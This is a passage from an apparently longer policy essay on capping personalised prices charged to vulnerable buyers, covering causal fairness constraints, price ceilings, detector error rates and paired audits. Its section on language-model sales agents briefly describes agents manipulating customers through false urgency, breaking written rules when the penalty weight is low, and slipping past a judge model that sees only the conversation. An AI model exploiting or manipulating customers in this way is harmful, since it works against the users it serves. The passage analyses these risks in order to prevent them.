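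An agent could apply the limit by predicting how the buyer would respond to each price if she weren't vulnerable. For example, if a heater costs the shop $30 and the agent can charge $55 or $90, it would estimate the probability that she would buy at each of those prices.

| Price | Boiler broken: chance of purchase | Expected profit | Boiler working: chance of purchase | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
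| $55 | 90% | $22.50 | 60% | $15.00 |
| $90 | 80% | $48.00 | 10% | $6.00 |

An ordinary agent charges the mother with the broken boiler $90, while one that must use the right-hand columns charges her $55 and still makes an expected $22.50.

An agent that talks to customers could also make them vulnerable. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) uses diagrams of causes and effects to work out what an agent has an incentive to observe or control. A pricing agent has an incentive to observe whether a customer's boiler has failed. A sales chatbot also has an incentive to control the customer's state of mind, for example by warning her that stock is running out.

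*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove an agent's incentive to control parts of the world that the designer marks as "delicate". The agent's objective counts only the effects of its actions that don't pass through those parts. If a customer's state of mind is marked as delicate, the agent gains nothing by frightening her. It could still gain by noticing that she is already frightened, so the designer would also need to impose the limit p ≤ p₀.

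Designers also have to decide which effects of a vulnerability to undo. In the earlier insurance example, people who weren't confident with money paid £30 more on average, because more of them had stayed with their insurer for years. If the designer compares each customer with a confident person who has stayed equally long, the limit changes nothing. If the designer assumes that more of these customers would have switched had they been confident, the limit removes the £30 difference.

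*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives a formula for this choice. For yes-or-no decisions D, it requires

E[D with A changed along the paths Π | W] = E[D | W]

where Π is the set of causal chains that the designer considers unfair and W is what people must have in common for the comparison. When there are finitely many kinds of people, the condition is linear, and ordinary optimization software can handle it. An agent that picks from a fixed list of prices could use a similar condition, so the calculation is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

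The main obstacle is that nobody can observe the same buyer with and without a vulnerability at the same time. For a temporary emergency, a seller can compare a customer's purchases before and after it. That doesn't work for an 82-year-old woman who has always had difficulty with comparison websites. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) warns that a fairness rule that doesn't match the real causes can produce misleading and undesirable outcomes.

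*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that we must first choose which imaginary world to compare with the real one. In the stranded traveller's case, if her flight hadn't been cancelled, she would have slept at home and wouldn't have paid for a hotel. The comparison makes sense only if, in the imaginary world, she still needs a room but has had a week to look for one.

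### A ceiling at the ordinary price

A simpler limit compares a buyer with other buyers instead of with an imaginary version of herself:

p ≤ p̄(c)

where p̄(c) is what the seller charges people who cost the same to serve and aren't in need. Ann and Ben aren't in need and pay $60, so Eve pays $60 too. The table adds her to the four buyers.

| | Cal's price | Eve's price | Dan buys? | Profit | Consumer surplus |
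|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single price of $60 | $60 | $60 | No | $160 | $20 |
| Unrestricted personal prices | $90 | $90 | Yes | $235 | −$40 |
| Cap at informed value | $50 | $90 | Yes | $195 | $0 |
| Ceiling of $60 | $60 | $60 | Yes | $175 | $20 |
| Cap and ceiling together | $50 | $60 | Yes | $165 | $30 |

The ceiling saves Eve $30, but Cal still loses $10, so a seller would need both limits to protect them both. Even with both limits, the seller earns more than under a single price. The causal constraint gives the same result as the last row if the seller knows what Cal and Eve would otherwise have paid.

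Kallus and Zhou distinguish value-based prices, which are based on what a customer will pay, from risk-based prices, which are based on what the customer is likely to cost the seller, as in lending and insurance. The ceiling limits only value-based prices. To apply it, the seller needs to know its costs and its ordinary price. If the ceiling applies to everyone, the seller doesn't need to know who is vulnerable.

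The definition of the ordinary price affects both how much the seller can charge Eve and whether it serves Dan. If the ordinary price were the highest price that anyone not in need pays, one sale to a rich man at $90 would let the seller charge Eve $90. If it were the average of what Ann, Ben and Dan pay, it would be $51.67, and Dan's discount would lower Eve's ceiling by $8.33. With two buyers in Eve's position, the seller would lose $16.67 on them by serving Dan and gain only $15 from him, so it would stop serving him. The median price, after all discounts, avoids both problems here, because it stays at $60 whether or not Dan buys.

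A ceiling can also raise the ordinary price. Suppose 90 ordinary buyers have values spread evenly from $0 to $100, and ten stranded buyers would each pay $90. The product still costs the seller $20. The most profitable price for the ordinary buyers alone is $60. When the stranded buyers must get the same price, the most profitable price rises to $65.56, because the extra profit from them exceeds the profit lost on ordinary buyers. The stranded buyers save $24.44 each, and ordinary buyers who still buy pay $5.56 more.

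The ceiling removes only the extra money the seller makes because Eve is stranded, so it does not make the ordinary price fair. Wertheimer would compare Eve's price with a competitive one, which might be close to the $20 cost.

### Written rules for language-model agents

A shop that uses a language model to sell can also give it rules in plain words, such as never to charge more because a customer is in trouble. To train the model on such rules, a developer can reward it for

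profit − λ × s

where s is another model's score for how badly a conversation broke the rules, and λ is the weight on obeying them. If λ is too low, the agent will break a rule whenever the sale is worth it. And if the scoring model sees only the conversation, it will find nothing wrong with a polite, truthful offer to sell Eve the product for $90, because it can't see that Ann paid $60.

The companies that build these models publish their own rules. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including minimizing harm, honesty and supporting people's ability to choose for themselves. Another is care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as attending to the circumstances of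 the people affected and following social and professional norms.

The strictest relevant rule appears in the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, where OpenAI (2025) said it would not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the previous one and found these red lines unchanged. They give OpenAI grounds to object if a shop's chatbot frightens customers into buying. But they don't mention prices, and an accurate price is not manipulation in the ordinary sense.

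The Model Spec's order of authority also favours the shop. A shop that builds a sales agent on OpenAI's models is a "developer", and its customer is a "user". If their instructions conflict, the developer's prevail within OpenAI's own limits. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it expects those that restrict users too much to lose business to competitors. This competition does little to protect Eve, who can't go to another shop.

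The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 addresses the seller's role more directly. Businesses may restrict what Claude does for users, but may not turn it against users' interests. Claude also may not manipulate users, such as by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. These rules, too, are clearer about what an agent may say to Eve than about what it may charge her.

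In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the new Model Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and recommends raising information the person may have overlooked. An agent that followed this advice would tell a buyer like Cal why the product may be worth less to him than he thinks.

Models don't always follow their written rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI says the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own specifications. It generated prompts for each statement and had the developer's own models judge the answers. This is a fairly lenient test, but it still found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent.

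*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own published test suite. But an average score could hide harm to a few vulnerable customers.

Written rules therefore seem better suited to an agent's words than to its prices. A shop can have a separate program calculate the price ceiling and block any offer above it, much as a filter checked every price the sales agent Javo quoted.

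### Who is vulnerable?

If a limit protects only some buyers, the seller has to identify them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 buyers are vulnerable, and a detector catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 90 of the other 900.

| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

More than half of the flags are wrong, and the detector misses 20 people. In general, the share of flags that are right is

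sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of buyers who are vulnerable, s is the share of them that the detector catches, and f is the share of other buyers it wrongly flags. Here the result is 47 percent. For 95 percent of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only four of the 900 other buyers, a rate of less than half a percent.

These numbers matter for the "reasonable certainty" test in the proposed Article 13 of the EU's Digital Fairness Act. A seller whose flags were right 47 percent of the time could hardly be sure that any one buyer was vulnerable, and a seller with no detector would be even less sure. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog concludes that this test and the lack of a duty to collect more data make the ban narrower than the headlines suggest.

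The same threshold would apply to the proposal's ban on profiling-based advertising to minors. It makes more sense there because a date of birth shows whether someone is a minor, while no document shows whether grief or debt has impaired a person's judgement.

A seller that only wants to protect people doesn't need to be nearly as sure that a buyer is vulnerable. If it wrongly flags a buyer and applies the ceiling, it loses a surcharge at most. Suppose the 100 vulnerable buyers and 90 rich ones would each pay $90, and everyone else pays $60. The table compares applying a $60 ceiling only to flagged buyers with applying it to everybody, assuming the detector wrongly flags nine of the rich buyers.

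| | Ceiling for flagged buyers | Ceiling for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable buyers who still pay $90 | 20 | 0 |
| Rich buyers who still pay $90 | 81 | 0 |
| Surcharges the seller gives up | $2,670 | $5,700 |
| People the seller assesses for vulnerability | 1,000 | 0 |

The last row covers the loss of privacy. The seller has to judge the health, finances or state of mind of all 1,000 people to protect 80 of them. CIPL warns that protecting consumers by categories such as age or health status could conflict with existing safeguards for personal data. Keeping a list of vulnerable customers is also dangerous, because a later manager could sell it or use it to raise prices. BEUC objects to profiles with labels such as "fragile senior", which companies can use to set prices or exclude people.

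A seller could reduce the risk by letting an outside body hold the flags and check the prices, so that neither the sales staff nor the pricing agent saw the flags. But someone would still have to collect the data. A universal ceiling costs the seller an extra $3,030 in this example, but it protects the other 20 vulnerable buyers, and nobody has to be assessed.

### Refusals, fees and new proxies

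A seller that can't charge vulnerable people more might refuse to serve them if doing so costs more than the price it can charge. At a price of $60, the seller makes $40 on Eve, the same as on Ann, so it has no reason to turn her away. But if it costs $65 to get the product to her, a ceiling of $60 guarantees a loss, and she goes without something she values at $90.

The ceiling therefore has to rise with cost:

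p ≤ p̄ + (cᵢ − c̄)

where cᵢ is the cost of serving this buyer and c̄ is the cost of serving an ordinary one. Eve's ceiling becomes $105, and the seller can charge her the full $90. She gets no surplus, but the seller makes only $25 on her, less than it makes on Ann, so it isn't profiting from her being stranded.

A seller can also count the cost of being available in an emergency. If a shop spends $600 a night to stay open for 20 customers, it can add $30 to each night-time purchase, whether the customer is desperate or just prefers shopping late.

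Limited stock is harder to deal with. If a price ceiling of $150 covers only people in need, a hotel with one room left has a reason to turn away the stranded traveller and sell the room to a rich guest for $400. A ceiling for everyone removes that reason, because both would pay $150.

A seller can also move its gains somewhere the limit doesn't reach. It might charge Cal $50 and enrol him in a $20 service plan that he doesn't notice. The limit therefore has to cover everything he will pay:

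p + f ≤ v

where f is the later charges he can be expected to pay and v is his informed value before those charges. In the earlier bank example, a cap on the account fee alone would have been useless, because the bank made its money from naive customers through overdrafts. Steering causes a similar problem. If the agent can't charge Eve more than $60 for the basic product, it might hide that product and show her only a $95 version.

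A pricing agent that learns from customers' refusals will keep finding new proxies for vulnerability. If a seller deletes searches for emergency repairs from the data, the agent may learn that people who open only one shop's page accept higher prices. Regulators can't ban every proxy in advance, but they could test the prices the system sets and repeat the test after each update.

### Testing with paired buyers

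A paired test compares the offers a pricing agent makes to two buyers who differ only in the vulnerability being tested. The agent passes if the vulnerable buyer never gets a worse offer. Auditors of online prices use a similar method, but they work from outside the seller's system and have to build believable customer accounts. A seller, or a regulator with access to the system, can copy a real customer's record, change the signs of vulnerability and run the agent on both copies.

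Suppose a regulator tests the app that sold Marta her fridge by copying her record without the declined payments, and both versions get a price of €420. The app may still have charged her more because of her distress, since she also searched for short-term loans and looked at only one shop, and the agent may have relied on those facts. The regulator has to change everything that would have been different if she hadn't been in distress, which again requires a causal model. If a new copy with no declined payments, no loan searches and visits to three shops gets a price of €350, the app charges €70 for distress and its usual consequences.

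That result should be interpreted with care, because people may also visit three shops for reasons unrelated to money. A tester can change one sign at a time, then all of them together, to see which ones the price depends on. The price differences from the individual changes may not sum to the difference from changing everything, because signs such as late-night shopping and an old phone can be much more informative together than separately.

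For an agent that adds random variation to its prices, the tester can give both copies the same random draw. Language models are less predictable, because two conversations with the same customer can end at different prices. If the prices vary with a standard deviation of $15 and each copy has 200 conversations, the standard error of the difference is

15 × √(2/200) = $1.50

so the test can reliably detect a surcharge of more than about $3. A smaller one would need more conversations, which cost little when the customers are simulated.

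The tester should record the whole offer, including fees, the products shown and whether the agent agrees to sell at all. Otherwise the test would miss the refusals and service plans described above. To test for mistakes like Cal's, one copy of the customer can mention having read the correct facts while the other repeats the common misconception. If the second copy gets a higher price, the agent is charging for the error.

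Paired tests can check whether an agent responds to a vulnerability, but not whether its ordinary price is reasonable, so an agent that charges everyone €420 passes even if that is too much.

### Letting hardship lower a price but not raise it

The same comparison leads to a rule about how an agent may use a sign of hardship:

p(x, h) ≤ p(x, 0), for every x and h

where h is the sign of hardship, zero means that it is absent, and x is the rest of the buyer's data. The app could use Marta's distress score to charge her €320 instead of €350, but not €420.

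The discount-only rule suits cases where the same sign can mean different things. A failed card payment may come from someone like Dan, who can't pay more than $35, or from someone like Eve, who will pay $90 because she has no choice. A ban on using failed payments to set prices would protect Eve, but Dan could lose his discount. The discount-only rule protects Eve and still lets the seller offer Dan the lower price.

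The comparison has to hold for every kind of customer, not just on average. Suppose an agent prices for 100 people with failed payments. It lowers the price by €10 for 90 of them and raises it by €70 for the ten who also seem to be in a hurry. The average price falls by €2, but the ten who pay more are the people who most need the rule.

A general permission to give discounts would be much weaker, because the app could raise its list price and send coupons to everyone except people in distress. The rule above prevents this by comparing what people with and without the sign actually pay. BEUC's proposed exception for price reductions would need similar wording.

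Some hardship raises a seller's costs. A declined payment may predict that a borrower won't repay, and a lender that could never factor this into its prices might stop lending to people with declined payments. For credit, the rule could apply to the margin left after expected losses, so the lender could charge for the risk but not for the borrower's lack of alternatives.

Once hardship lowers prices, people have a reason to fake it. Shoppers might search for "emergency boiler repair" before buying any heater. A seller can ask for proof, such as receipt of a benefit, but that excludes people too embarrassed or exhausted to provide it. Faking is more of a problem for discounts than for protection from surcharges, since someone who fakes an emergency to avoid a surcharge gets only the ordinary price.

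### Who sets the benchmark

Each of these limits on price depends on a baseline, and the amount of overpayment varies widely with the baseline chosen. If Eve pays $90, she overpays by $30 compared with the ordinary price, by $70 compared with a competitive price equal to cost, and by nothing compared with going without the product. A seller free to choose the baseline would prefer the last. A regulator that set the price itself might set it below cost and end sales.

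The UK's ban on price walking is a compromise. The FCA chose the new-customer price as the benchmark, but each insurer sets that price and has some reason to keep it low. A hotel's benchmark could likewise be the price it offers for the same night to people who still have time to look elsewhere. For a gym, the benchmark could be based on how many visits similar members make.

A benchmark price excludes gains from vulnerability only if enough of the customers who set it compare prices. Nearly everyone who arranges a funeral, for example, is bereaved and short of time, so the price most of them pay may already reflect their vulnerability. The best available comparison might be what the same funeral director charges people who plan their own funerals years in advance.
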